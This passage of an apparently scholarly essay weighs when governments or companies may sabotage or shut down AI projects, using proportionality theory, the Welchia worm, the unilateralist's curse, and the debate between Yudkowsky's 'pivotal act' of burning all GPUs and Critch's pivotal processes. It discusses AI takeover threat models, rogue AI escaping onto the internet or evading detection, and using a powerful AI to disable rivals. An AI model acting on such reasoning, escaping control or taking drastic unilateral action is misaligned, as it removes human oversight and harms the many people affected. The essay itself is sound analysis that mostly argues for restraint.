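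In the original example, intervening against all 140 flagged projects would prevent more harm than it caused, but 95 of those projects are safe.

### Harm to liable and innocent parties

The formula adds up harm regardless of who suffers it. McMahan separates two kinds of proportionality. An act violates narrow proportionality if it harms people more than their liability to defensive harm allows. It violates wide proportionality if it harms people who are not liable at all, unless it is the lesser evil by a wide margin.

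*The Limits of Self-Defense* compares killing two culpable attackers with killing one innocent bystander as a side effect of self-defence. Killing the attackers can be proportionate even though more people die, because both are liable. *Justifying Harm* (Rodin 2011) adds that harms to several attackers don't accumulate when we judge liability. If fifty villains attack one victim, each of them is still liable. If a rescuer justifiably knocks over a bystander, the bystander keeps his rights, and the rescuer owes him an apology or compensation.

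Suppose that 15 of the 20 units in *C* fall on a negligent developer, who is liable to that much harm, and 5 fall on its users. If we leave out the developer's 15 and count the users' 5 three times, the break-even chance is 0.12. If the developer isn't liable, we count all 20 three times and the break-even chance is 0.27 again. The second calculation applies to the 95 owners whom the test wrongly flagged, because their projects threaten nobody. A false alarm lowers the benefit of intervening and makes the harm to the owner harder to justify.

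A developer that ran a careless test may be liable to lose the test and a few weeks of work, but perhaps not its whole business. McMahan thinks an act that imposes more harm than a party is liable to bear can still be permissible if the extra harm is the lesser evil. He is unsure whether an intervener should prefer to impose that extra harm on the partly responsible developer or on an innocent third party. The developer seems the better choice, because it helped create the threat.

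Some benefits shouldn't count either. McMahan doubts that economic benefits to some innocent people can cancel economic harm to others, although a benefit can offset a loss that the same person suffers. For example, when a government withdraws a model, rival developers gain customers, but that gain shouldn't be subtracted from the owner's loss.

Rodin also gives two examples that complicate the role of *p*. If your faulty watering system is sure to do $100 of damage to my carpet, I may do $100 of damage to the system to stop it. If the chance is only 10%, I must do less. But if someone points a gun with one loaded chamber out of ten at another person and is about to pull the trigger, Rodin thinks lethal force seems permissible. A plain sum would forbid lethal force here, because it weighs a certain death against a one-in-ten chance of death. The sum therefore gives too much protection to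 people who wrongly threaten lives and too little to bystanders.

### Harm done and harm allowed

Counting *C* three times reflects the common view that it is worse to harm people than to let them come to harm. McMahan imagines soldiers who can save 20 civilians by destroying a military target, but the attack would unavoidably kill 10 others. He thinks the attack is disproportionate even though it would save twice as many people as it killed.

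In an illustration he calls artificially precise, killing five innocent people as a side effect of saving 100 is proportionate and killing six is not, so the ratio there is about 20 to one, not three to one. If every unit of *C* counted 20 times, the break-even chance would be 1.4, so even certain disaster wouldn't justify the intervention. But that ratio is for killing, and lost working hours surely deserve a much smaller one. In the example, certain disaster could still justify the intervention with any multiplier up to 14.

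McMahan applies a stricter standard when harming innocent people is the means of achieving the goal. Killing five people as a means might be disproportionate even if it saved 300, though he would permit it to save 10,000. The same standard applies when a government cuts off a model's users so that their complaints will force the owner to give in. Justifying the users' loss then takes a larger benefit than if the government were only trying to stop the model.

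Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, would reject these multipliers. A person who dies because officials hesitated loses as much as one who dies because they acted. This objection is stronger for governments than for companies, because a government has a duty to protect its public and can less easily excuse itself by saying that it only let a disaster happen. For a company that breaks into another company's servers, a multiplier well above one seems right.

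Retaliation involves another person's choice, and McMahan thinks that harm provoked in this way should count at a somewhat reduced weight. He considers an unjust aggressor that threatens to destroy an ally's capital if its victim keeps fighting. He thinks the victim can't ignore the threat just because someone else would carry it out, but he also rejects counting the deaths as if the victim had caused them directly. If the intervener counts *R* at half, the break-even chance in the original example falls from 0.13 to 0.10. A state planning sabotage can't reasonably discount retaliation much more than that if it expects its own citizens to suffer it.

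### Users who depend on the system

McMahan's account also applies to harm to users. In a variant of his military example, the attack kills ten enemy fighters who also work as medics, and ten civilians later die because the medics aren't there to operate on them. He thinks this attack can be proportionate, because preventing a rescue is easier to justify than killing. Switching off a model that helps doctors diagnose patients resembles this case. Secretly corrupting the model so that it recommends the wrong dose is much worse, because the intervener then injures the patients directly. An intervener that can either stop a system or degrade it should usually stop it, since users can see that it has stopped and look for help elsewhere.

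A model's owner is no less liable to intervention because patients depend on the model. Rodin makes the same point about a villain who is also a famous surgeon. The villain is still liable to defensive killing even if five people will die without his operations, but their deaths count when we ask whether killing him is the lesser evil.

Intervening soon after a system's release disrupts users less, because few have come to depend on it, but the intervener is also more likely to be wrong. Fable 5 had been available for only three days when it went offline, according to *The Weekly Inference*, a blog by the law firm Steptoe. Few businesses can have rebuilt their work around it in that time. Waiting a year would have given officials better evidence about the danger, but many more people would then have relied on the model.

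### Reversibility and precedent

A mistaken intervention does less harm if the intervener can undo it. Suppose inspectors can clear a safe project in a few days, so that a mistaken halt does a harm of 5 instead of 20. The break-even chance then falls from 0.13 to about 0.09. This is a good argument for short halts that expire unless someone renews them, but it holds only if the inspectors actually inspect the project and the owner can resume it where it stopped.

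An intervention sets a precedent for later ones. Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* quotes Anthropic's argument that the standard behind the June order, applied across the industry, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company also suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. If that is right, a test based only on whether someone can jailbreak a model will flag every model. The chance that a flagged project is dangerous would then be the same as for any other project, 5% in the example. Officials could answer that they look at how easy a jailbreak is and what it unlocks. They would then need to state that standard so that others could check whether it separates dangerous models from safe ones.

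A precedent can also do good, because developers that expect regulators to act on serious flaws have a reason to fix them before launch. But if one government withdraws a model on secret evidence, others can cite the example to justify removing a product for political reasons. The size of these effects is hard to estimate, so an intervener should at least ask whether it would accept the same conduct from a government it distrusts.

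### When the feared harm is enormous or unknown

Nobody knows *H* with much confidence for advanced AI. In the example, a value of 100 would put the break-even chance above 1, so no probability could justify acting. A value of 10,000 would put it at about 0.013. One practical approach is to calculate the value of *H* at which the intervention breaks even. For a flagged project with *p* = 0.32, the original intervention breaks even when *H* is about 415. The intervener doesn't need an exact value if all credible estimates are well above that figure, or all are well below it. If there are credible estimates on both sides, the intervener can't tell from this calculation whether acting is justified, and whoever bears the burden of proof has failed to meet it.

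If *H* is one million, the break-even chance falls to about one in 7,500, which is so low that a vague suspicion could justify almost anything. Still, there are good reasons to give a very large *H* a lot of weight. Each death in a disaster that kills a million people matters as much as any other. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. McMahan also allows exceptions to his constraints when the numbers are large enough, as when he permits killing five people to save 10,000.

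One objection is that anyone can then win an argument by naming a bigger catastrophe. Philosophers call a related problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him a huge reward. However unlikely Pascal thinks the reward is, the stranger can make up for it by promising a larger one. An intervener can similarly make up for weak evidence by describing a frightening scenario. The intervener also can't reliably tell a chance of one in 7,500 from one in 75,000, although the decision depends on the difference.

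The other objection is that intervening can also cause enormous harm. A strike meant to prevent a catastrophe could start a war, so an intervener who counts the worst thing the system might do also has to count the worst thing the intervention might provoke. If both *H* and *R* are one million and the other values stay the same, the break-even chance is about 0.17, slightly higher than in the original example. When retaliation could be as bad as the original danger, *C* hardly matters and the threshold is close to *q/e*.

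The second objection is more convincing because it doesn't require anyone to ignore large harms. The size of a possible disaster is a good reason to investigate, prepare and take reversible measures that need few resources. It shouldn't reduce the evidence an intervener needs for *p* before seriously harming innocent people.

### "A Climb to Armageddon"

An intervention can also succeed and still leave the world worse off, if preventing a small failure makes a larger one possible later. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. At four feet above the ground she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher. Giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a fatal fall. Their argument about AI has four premises:

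1. A safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. Safety measures raise the power that we should expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. If we expect an act to make things go worse, we shouldn't do it.

If safety measures let developers reach more powerful models before something goes wrong, and failures of more powerful models do more harm, then we shouldn't provide those measures. This argument would count against some interventions more than others. Forcing a developer to repair one flaw may make a later failure worse, since the developer can now continue to a more powerful model. Stopping a training run doesn't have this effect unless the developer later resumes and catches up.

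Optimists reject the first premise, because safety may improve faster than danger grows. In principle, this can work without perfect safety. If the chance of failure is 1% this year and halves every year, the chance that a failure ever happens stays below 2%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such progress is possible, because safety measures depend on fallible people and precise control is much harder than damage. Even if safety and danger grew equally fast, a temporary lapse could be disastrous. These are reasons to expect failures, but they fall well short of showing that failure is certain.

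Another reply is that backups, spare hospital systems and isolated networks could make a later failure less damaging, which would undermine the second premise. Cappelen and colleagues answer that damage is harder to undo than to cause, and that these measures may encourage developers to continue. They accept that some measures both help prevent a failure and limit its damage, like handles on a cliff that a climber can also grab as she falls.

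Others object that the argument focuses on the first failure when we should care about total harm. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. If we can save only the village, we obviously should, even though the first successful attack will then be larger. They agree, but answer that AI failures don't follow a fixed list, and that an early disaster might lead people to prevent a later one.

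The objection about total harm is the most useful one for judging interventions, because the harm from the later disaster can be included in the calculation. In the original example, an intervention against a system with *p* = 0.2 has a net benefit of 20. A 2% chance that it leads to a later failure that does an extra 1000 units of harm would cancel that benefit. Interveners therefore have one more possible harm to estimate, and they may find that it is small.

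Letting a small AI failure happen as a warning could do harm without teaching anyone anything. OpenAI resumed its tests despite the early warnings and stopped using the research model only after the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that people can easily overlook minor failures. Cappelen and colleagues define an AI failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. If an official could prevent such an event but let it happen for the sake of the lesson, that would also be a moral problem, because the official would be treating the victims as a means of educating everyone else.

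### The Welchia worm

In August 2003 someone released Welchia, also called Nachi, a worm that broke into Windows computers through the same flaw as the Blaster worm. It deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch for the flaw. It is a well-documented example of an intrusion that did damage even though many people called it a friendly worm.

The US Navy had kept the Blaster worm out by updating its antivirus software, and was still testing Microsoft's patch because earlier patches had caused problems. Welchia, a worm meant to remove Blaster, got in before the Navy installed the patch. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that Welchia brought web services on 50,000 computers to a near standstill. A Navy captain later said he wished they had installed the patch two days earlier. The flaw was a real danger, but the Navy knew about it and already had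 a temporary defence against Blaster.

In September Welchia reached the State Department, whose system for screening visa applicants went down. ESJ's *State Department Blames Welchia Virus for Shutdown* (2003) reported that nobody could issue a US visa anywhere in the world for nine hours. But the damage may have been milder. *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* cites an Associated Press report that the outage lasted "a few hours" and was not a major problem, and a spokeswoman said the infection hadn't damaged the screening system.

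The worm also infected cash machines at two financial institutions. Poulsen (2003), in *Nachi worm infected Diebold ATMs*, called this the first confirmed case of malicious code getting into cash machines. The infected machines scanned for other targets so aggressively that the banks' security systems cut them off. Their manufacturer, Diebold, had neglected to install the patch on them, but a company executive knew of no Diebold machine that Blaster had infected.

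Much of this damage came from the way Welchia spread. Weaver and Ellis found that it flooded local networks with traffic and disrupted them far more than Blaster did. Its repairs were unreliable too. eWeek reported that the first version failed to check whether Windows 2000 machines needed a particular update before patching them, and that this and other errors caused problems on many systems. An outsider is especially likely to make such errors because it can't test a repair on every network it will reach.

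Weaver and Ellis also dispute that Welchia's author meant well. The worm opened a backdoor, a hidden way into the computers it infected, and they think its author patched machines mainly to remove a competing worm and avoid infecting the same machine twice. The author's motive makes little difference to *C*, because the same code could have flooded the Navy's network even if the author had been sincere.

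It is hard to say whether Welchia did more harm than good overall, because the news covered failures such as a visa system that stopped working, but not the computers it successfully cleaned. But there is some evidence that *e* is low for worms that race to protect machines before a malicious worm arrives. Weaver and Ellis simulated an attack on 300,000 vulnerable machines and released an equally fast protective worm once the malicious one had infected 30 of them. In the median run, the protective worm saved less than 3% of the machines. With *e* at 0.03, the break-even chance in this section's example would be above 1. Even if both worms were released at the same moment, the protective worm would be expected to save only half the machines.

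Weaver and Ellis warn that a government's protective worm could spread to another country, which might treat serious damage as an act of war. In *Benevolent Worms*, Schneier (2008) objects to such worms whatever their purpose, because good software lets people choose what to install and is easy to stop or remove. Welchia was due to delete itself at the start of 2004, but the Navy, the State Department and the banks had already cleaned up after it by then.

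## Acting alone: the unilateralist's curse and the pivotal act

Many programmers could have released a worm like Welchia in August 2003. Nearly all of them chose not to, but one person did, and the Navy's network slowed severely. Similarly, when several governments or companies are each able to disable someone's AI system, it can go down because just one of them overestimates the benefit of acting, even if they all care about the common good and weigh the harms honestly. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

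### How the model works

Suppose five governments can each sabotage a foreign training run. The sabotage has a true value *V*, the net benefit we would calculate if we knew all the relevant facts. Nobody knows them all, so each government makes an estimate equal to *V* plus a random error, and goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and average zero, so no government leans towards action.

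Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is no larger than *x*. If the sabotage is harmful, one government wrongly approves it with probability

*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)

and the probability that at least one of *N* governments does so is

*P* = 1 − [*F*(−*V*)]ᴺ

Suppose that *V* is −1 and that the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error. A government wrongly chooses sabotage only if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. The probability that all five hold back is 0.84⁵, or about 0.42, so the sabotage goes ahead 58% of the time. With ten governments the figure is 82%, and with twenty it is 97%.

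The most optimistic government decides for everyone. The highest of five estimates is on average 1.16 above the truth, so in this case the average highest estimate is slightly positive. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth. Bostrom and colleagues stress that nobody in their model is selfish or biased, so picking well-meaning interveners doesn't solve the problem.

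Their historical examples include the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. At first he told nobody, and other scientists may have kept quiet for the same reason. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told colleagues, which led to Britain's bomb project. He later thought he had overestimated the German threat. Whether he was wrong to speak is still debatable, but he acted on a guess about a rival's secret programme, as a government would have to do before sabotaging a foreign AI project.

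The governments could agree to act only if enough of them approve. The table shows how often five governments would make each kind of mistake under different rules, with the same errors as before.

| Who must approve | Harmful act (*V* = −1) goes ahead | Useful act (*V* = +1) is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 58% | 0.01% |
| Any two | 18% | 0.3% |
| A majority | 3% | 3% |
| All five | 0.01% | 58% |

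Requiring unanimity creates the opposite problem. If the sabotage would do good, each government still has a 16% chance of wrongly opposing it, and one objection is enough to stop it. Bostrom and colleagues count this as a form of the same curse. They mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes presumably protect a national interest, but others may come from misjudging what a resolution would do.

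Majority rule does well in the table because the table gives equal weight to missing a useful intervention and carrying out a harmful one. Someone who fears a catastrophe won't weigh them equally. If useful and harmful interventions come up equally often, and the error rates stay the same, letting any one government act beats majority rule once a missed useful intervention is about 18 times as bad as a harmful one. People who think AI could kill everyone would put the ratio far higher. But they would first have to show that harmful interventions are so much less serious, and a strike that might start a war between nuclear powers is too serious to fit that assumption.

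Requiring two approvals, instead of letting a government act alone, cuts the rate of harmful acts from 58% to 18% and blocks hardly any useful ones. An intervener that can't wait for a formal vote may still have time to show its evidence to one other party that has no reason to agree with it.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for people who act for the common good in a group where any member can carry out or block something alone. Each of them should become less willing to act or block alone, by enough that the group as a whole no longer does so too often. Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to achieve this.

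The simplest remedy is to share data and reasoning before anyone acts. If one government has found a flaw in the intelligence about a training run, the others may drop their plans when they hear of it. But governments keep their sources secret, and possible interveners may not know who the others are. Sharing can also be dangerous, since a company that circulates a working jailbreak to ask whether it is serious gives more people a way to misuse the model. And people who have seen the same evidence often still disagree.

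An actor can also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone. Its choice matters only if nobody else acts, and in that case the others have probably judged the act harmful. The actor should therefore require an estimate that is more than slightly positive. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for a case in which the true value is as likely to be positive as negative and is typically about one unit from zero. The threshold is 0.54 with two actors and 1 with four. In the earlier example, four actors who each act on any positive estimate would carry out a harmful act half the time. If each acts only when its estimate is above 1, they do so 9% of the time and miss a useful act of value +1 only 6% of the time.

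The blog post *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* extends this argument using game theory. If everyone else acts whenever acting looks good to them, a rational member of the group should never act, whatever their own opinion. But if everyone holds back regardless of their opinion, their inaction reveals nothing, and each member must again rely on their own judgement. The solution is to act on a favourable impression only some of the time. In the post's example of 15 people whose impressions are right 75% of the time, the probability of doing so should be about 15%.

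On those figures, a harmful act goes ahead 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone trusts their own impression. Rational actors therefore escape much of the curse, as the post argues, but a majority vote among the same 15 people would go wrong less than 2% of the time. A defence ministry also seems unlikely to decide at random whether to attack a data centre. The practical lesson is probably only that a government should ask why other governments with similar evidence haven't acted.

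The remaining approach is to defer to others in action without changing one's beliefs, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule helps, such as letting the tallest person decide, because the group then makes mistakes only as often as one person does. More sensibly, people can follow laws and customs that already settle who decides, hold a majority vote, or consider how such a vote would go. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They kept to this until a conference at Asilomar in 1975 produced guidelines.

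Obeying national law doesn't remove the unilateralist's curse when the possible interveners are states. If each government follows its own law, the one whose law and officials are most favourable to intervention will act. For example, the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic had a basis in US law, but that gave users in Britain no assurance that anyone outside the US government agreed with it.

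It is also unclear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act may leave out people who never developed the ability because they thought using it would be wrong. A vote among the states with the best cyber weapons would have this fault, since they would all have already decided that such weapons were worth having. The people the act would affect also have a strong claim to a say. The other voters might reasonably exclude a state that intends to go ahead whatever the result, because it would influence their conduct without giving up any of its own freedom.

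### Does the model fit AI interventions?

In the model, each government errs independently, but real governments often read the same intelligence reports. When any one of the five can act alone, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors makes the curse milder, lowering the chance that the harmful sabotage goes ahead from 58% to 41%. But the same correlation makes majority rule less reliable, raising its error rate from 3% to 11%. If all five rely entirely on one mistaken report, they make the same mistake and a vote adds nothing. An approving body therefore needs its own access to the evidence, because agreement among five governments that rely on one agency's assessment is little reassurance.

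Disagreements about values are a harder problem for the model. Suppose all five governments agree on the effects of sabotage, which would delay a dangerous project by six months and cut off a million users. Four think the delay isn't worth the harm to those users, but the fifth doesn't mind the harm because the users live abroad. Nobody has made an error, so sharing evidence won't change anyone's mind. A reader of *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a blog post against the principle of conformity, argues that in such cases we can no longer conclude that people will act too often.

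This is right about the mathematics, because "too often" requires a common standard of value, but it is much less comforting for the million users. When actors care about different things, the one that goes ahead will tend to be the one that cares least about the people it harms. An agreement to vote is still useful then, mainly to stop one party from imposing its priorities on the rest and only secondarily to correct mistakes. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the curse paper, also mentions self-interested actors, who can go wrong because their interests conflict with the common good or because they overestimate their own gains.

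*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises another objection, based on historical cases. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged a warning of American missiles to be false. Ignaz Semmelweis urged doctors to wash their hands when most of them saw no need. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the US government's secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. The world would probably be worse off if these men had followed the majority around them. The post adds that dissenters already face lawsuits, lost promotions and sometimes prison, so a principle of deferring to the majority would add to the pressure on them.

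Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves and concede much of it. They reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the American public. They also accept that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting an excessive respect for authority. If that respect is still too strong, removing the curse alone could make matters worse. In the 2013 version, they compare this to wearing a new boot on one foot and an old moccasin on the other.

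These three examples lend little support to sabotage, however. Semmelweis argued, Ellsberg released documents, and Petrov declined to pass on an alarm. None of them destroyed anything that belonged to someone else, and other people could still decide what to do about childbirth wards or the war. A person who finds a dangerous flaw in an AI system can follow Ellsberg by reporting it, but wiping the servers would take the decision away from everyone else.

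In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) argues that society often tolerates overconfident individuals because other institutions correct them. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on even if a computer model warns of side effects, because later trials exist to catch bad drugs. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most where such corrections are missing, as with small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. He thinks future AI combines all three. Cross-border sabotage has even fewer corrections than drug research, since no later review can stop a virus that has already deleted the data.

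Armstrong's argument also applies to the developers. A large technology company can put a new product in front of a vast number of people before regulators react, so he says it shouldn't rely on its own first impression of the harms and benefits. This leads to an intervener's best reply to the whole model, which is that building dangerous AI is itself a unilateral act. If ten developers judge independently whether to release a system whose true value is −1, at least one will release it 82% of the time. The intervener can claim to be correcting that mistake on behalf of everyone who had no say.

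The reply shows that the owner's decision deserves no special trust, but not that anyone who objects should be able to stop the owner. If any one of five governments can veto a system, the table's last row applies, and they will block a useful system 58% of the time. If developers can build alone and governments can attack alone, the result will depend on who moves last, and both sides will have reasons to hurry and to hide what they are doing. The existence of reckless developers is a good argument for a common rule for builders and interveners. Until there is one, it is a much better argument for brief halts than for destroying a project.

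### Yudkowsky's argument for a pivotal act

The hardest case for the principle of conformity is the pivotal act, a single decisive act that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. Its best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at more or less any intellectual task. He believes that AGI built with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. His case for a pivotal act runs roughly as follows:

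1. Once one developer can build AI capable of killing everyone, others will soon be able to, and one of them will build it without being able to control it.
2. Persuasion, laws and voluntary restraint will not stop all of them in time.
3. An early developer that can control its own AI could use it to stop the rest.
4. Nothing much less forceful would stop them.
5. So the early developer must stop them while it still can.

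Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs" (graphics processing units), the chips that developers use to train most AI models. He imagines an AI building microscopic machines that find and destroy these chips all over the world. He says that he doesn't advocate this, and that such an AI would be needlessly hard to make safe. The example is meant to show how powerful a pivotal act would have to be. He chose one he could honestly disown because he thinks every pivotal act he knows of is too far outside respectable opinion to propose openly.

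The argument is strong against half-measures. If six developers are each a few months from building something lethal, a company that makes only its own model safe protects nobody from the other five. Yudkowsky estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so too. He thinks an agreement among the leaders would only delay the danger unless progress in both chips and software stopped everywhere, because weaker and weaker groups would otherwise gain the same ability. In terms of the previous section's formula, he denies that ordinary interventions remove much of the risk.

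Whether one uncontrolled AI would be enough to kill everyone depends on how a conflict between advanced AI systems would go. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, a post that broadly accepts Yudkowsky's conclusion, tries to state the conditions. There would have to be an attack that defenders can't match, or one that lets a slightly smarter attacker beat a much better equipped opponent. The attack would also have to require few resources or be easy to hide. Nuclear weapons favour the attacker, but they require scarce uranium and a long development programme, which has helped to limit them to about nine countries. If no such attack exists, a large number of reasonably safe AI systems could defend people against a dangerous one, and nobody would have to strike first.

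The post argues that the conditions probably hold because an attacker can search every possible method for the one where defence is weakest. One reader replied that the same reasoning would have wrongly predicted an easy Russian victory in Ukraine, since Russia could also choose among many ways to attack. The post answers that states usually want to conquer their enemies, whereas an AI might want to annihilate them. That is a fair distinction, but both sides are guessing about weapons that nobody has invented. A developer that acted on such a guess would do certain and immense damage to prevent a war whose basic character it can't predict.

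The claim that an early developer could safely stop the rest looks weaker still, and Yudkowsky gives much of the reason himself. Any AI strong enough to destroy the world's GPUs is strong enough to kill everyone if its developer has failed to control it. He compares such systems to nuclear cores that melt down unless someone keeps them stable. He also thinks people get only one attempt, because they wouldn't survive a serious failure. The developer must therefore be right about its own AI, but companies have obvious reasons to overrate their own products.

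The unilateralist's curse makes this worse. Suppose five developers are each considering a pivotal act, and none has an AI safe enough to carry it out. Developers that notice a problem will wait, and the one that goes ahead will be the one whose tests missed it or whose managers were most willing to explain the results away. With the error rates from the first example, at least one developer goes ahead 58% of the time. So if only one developer is confident enough to act, it should take that as a sign that it has probably overlooked something.

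Most of the people the act would harm also did nothing to deserve it. GPUs run scientific simulations, medical imaging and children's games, and their owners are not liable in any sense that McMahan or his critics would accept. The developer could justify harming them only as the lesser evil. Saving everyone on Earth would surely be enough, but the developer would need strong evidence that everyone would otherwise die, and Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on several uncertain claims all being true. If someone gives each of the first four premises an 80% chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all four hold is about 41%.

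### Critch's objections and pivotal processes

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky that uncontrolled AGI could cause human extinction and that the world has to change course, but he objects to the idea that one developer should force that change. His criticism starts with how planning an attack affects a company, well before any attack takes place.

Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, argues that if a laboratory plans to burn everyone's GPUs, other laboratories will fear that it will destroy the world by mistake. They will then hurry to build AGI first and perhaps carry out their own pivotal act. This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky's argument, which relies on an early developer having enough time to make its AI safe, because the plan takes that time away. Keeping the plan secret would help only until someone resigned and talked about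 it.

Critch also worries about whom such a laboratory would hire. It would need staff willing to break into other companies and ignore national borders for the greater good, and they might have their own ideas about what that is. Critch imagines a chief executive wondering whether one of them will leave with a copy of the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the company. A laboratory full of people who distrust outsiders may also struggle to cooperate with anyone, including the regulators and other researchers who could check its work.

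Critch thinks a developer with a safe AGI has options other than a pivotal act. Before building the AGI, it will probably have created abilities that surprise most people. It can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible, and those outsiders can help to bring in regulation. Critch accepts that the world might need a way to disable computers in an emergency, such as an AI that has escaped onto the internet, but he doesn't think AI developers should prepare it. His objection is therefore partly about authority, so a defender of pivotal acts can't answer it merely by showing that someone must be able to shut down dangerous AI.

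Critch separates the result from how people bring it about. A pivotal outcome is a large change that puts humanity on a safer path. It can come from a pivotal act, in which one institution imposes the change, or from what Critch calls a pivotal process, in which many states and companies each bring about part of it. His example of an outcome is an "AI immune system", in which the internet is much more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to knock out computers that seem to be running rogue AI. One country might design the devices and others install them on their own territory. He thinks a pivotal process would be safer than a pivotal act because it could happen piece by piece, and because no single group would appear to be trying to take charge of the world.

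In the model's terms, a pivotal process requires more approvals. If a government has to agree before anyone installs the devices in its country, one overconfident laboratory can't impose them everywhere. But an AI developer could move its computers to a country that had refused to take part, so one refusal may defeat a process that needs everyone's cooperation, just as it blocks useful acts under a unanimity rule.

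Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Critch's example only sounds gentle because it is vague. He asked who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to a country that refused. He had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening these measures are. Another commenter pointed out that such an emitter would probably need an explosive charge, making it more like a missile. If the system wrongly detected a rogue AI in Russia or China, it might fire a missile at a nuclear power.

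These replies seriously weaken the example. An immune system with the power to destroy any computer on suspicion would require coercion on a large scale, and calling it a process doesn't remove the coercion. It may also need complicated detection software that a clever AI could hack. But a process lets people ask Yudkowsky's questions in advance, whereas a laboratory that burns the GPUs in secret answers all of them alone. A parliament, for example, can demand to know who controls the emitters before it votes to install them.

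A commenter in the discussion of Critch's post on another forum defends pivotal acts at greater length. The commenter distinguishes between an act that is unlikely to cause a disaster and one that is unlikely to be followed by one. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, US regulators blocked some tests that might have been faulty. This reduced the harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a careful laboratory that waits for everyone's approval may avoid causing a catastrophe while a reckless competitor causes one. The commenter would rather not add any hurdle that slows the most careful developers, unless it helps make their AI safe.

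The analogy is a good warning against treating delay as harmless, but it doesn't transfer very well to attacks on other people's property. Patients can refuse a laboratory's COVID test, and one bad test affects relatively few people, whereas nobody could refuse an attack on all the world's chips. The defence of Yudkowsky also depends on the careful laboratory being the one that acts, and the curse gives us reason to expect that it will be someone else.

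The same commenter objects to making pivotal acts a shameful subject. If humanity does need one, it will be better to have spent years examining the options than to improvise at the last minute. Some acts might be less destructive, such as using AGI to run very fast simulations of the best human thinkers, who could then watch the world's AI projects and intervene more precisely. This is a good reason to discuss pivotal acts in public. Critch worries about laboratories that intend to carry one out, and a university seminar on the subject is unlikely to start a race.

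A sceptic in the discussion thinks the phrase "pivotal act" leads people to overlook the combined effect of many smaller changes, such as persuading a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. The sceptic puts the chance that a planned pivotal act will be the solution at only about 2% to 5%, while the defender thinks most of humanity's hope lies in one. They disagree largely because they have different estimates of how likely disaster is without such an act. Someone nearly certain of extinction has far less to lose by trying a desperate measure than someone who thinks the world has a decent chance. The defender, however, rejects the word "desperate" and compares a pivotal act to the one key that fits a lock.

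### Are governments too slow?

Yudkowsky's claim that law and persuasion will come too late was easier to believe in June 2022, when he wrote it, before ChatGPT made most politicians pay attention to AI. In June 2026 the US government forced Fable 5 offline within days of its release, without waiting for a disaster or a new statute. California's proposed emergency powers would let state officials act just as quickly.

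The June order also shows that Critch's alternative can work, since it reportedly followed a warning from Amazon. A developer that believes a rival's model is dangerous can now expect that at least one government might listen and respond within days. Before attacking the rival, the developer would have to explain why it hadn't warned a government first. Where a government is willing to act, the premise that law is always too slow no longer justifies a private attack.

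But the speed of the June order doesn't show that it was a good decision. Yudkowsky could say that it was the wrong kind of action because it targeted a few security flaws instead of the race to build AGI, and that it removed a finished product but left Anthropic free to train the next one. The speed also concerns people who worry about the unilateralist's curse, because an executive department that can withdraw a model in three days on its own finding can also do so by mistake.

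The evidence is even weaker as an answer to Yudkowsky's full premise, which is about every developer in the world. An order can't recall a model whose weights anyone can download, because copies will already exist on thousands of computers. A government may also want the dangerous AI for itself, and impressive evidence could then persuade it to speed the project up. And a US order has no force over a foreign laboratory that doesn't depend on American chips or customers, especially if its government is funding the work.

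## Preventive sabotage of another state's AI project

A government that fears a foreign AI project can't order it to stop. If talks fail, it may consider hacking or bombing the project, usually before the project has hurt anyone, because an AI powerful enough to justify an attack may be impossible to stop once it works. The right of self-defence lets a company act against an agent that is stealing its passwords, but it doesn't obviously cover a preventive attack. People who defend such sabotage have to show that a state may act against a threat that doesn't exist yet.

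### Pre-emption and prevention

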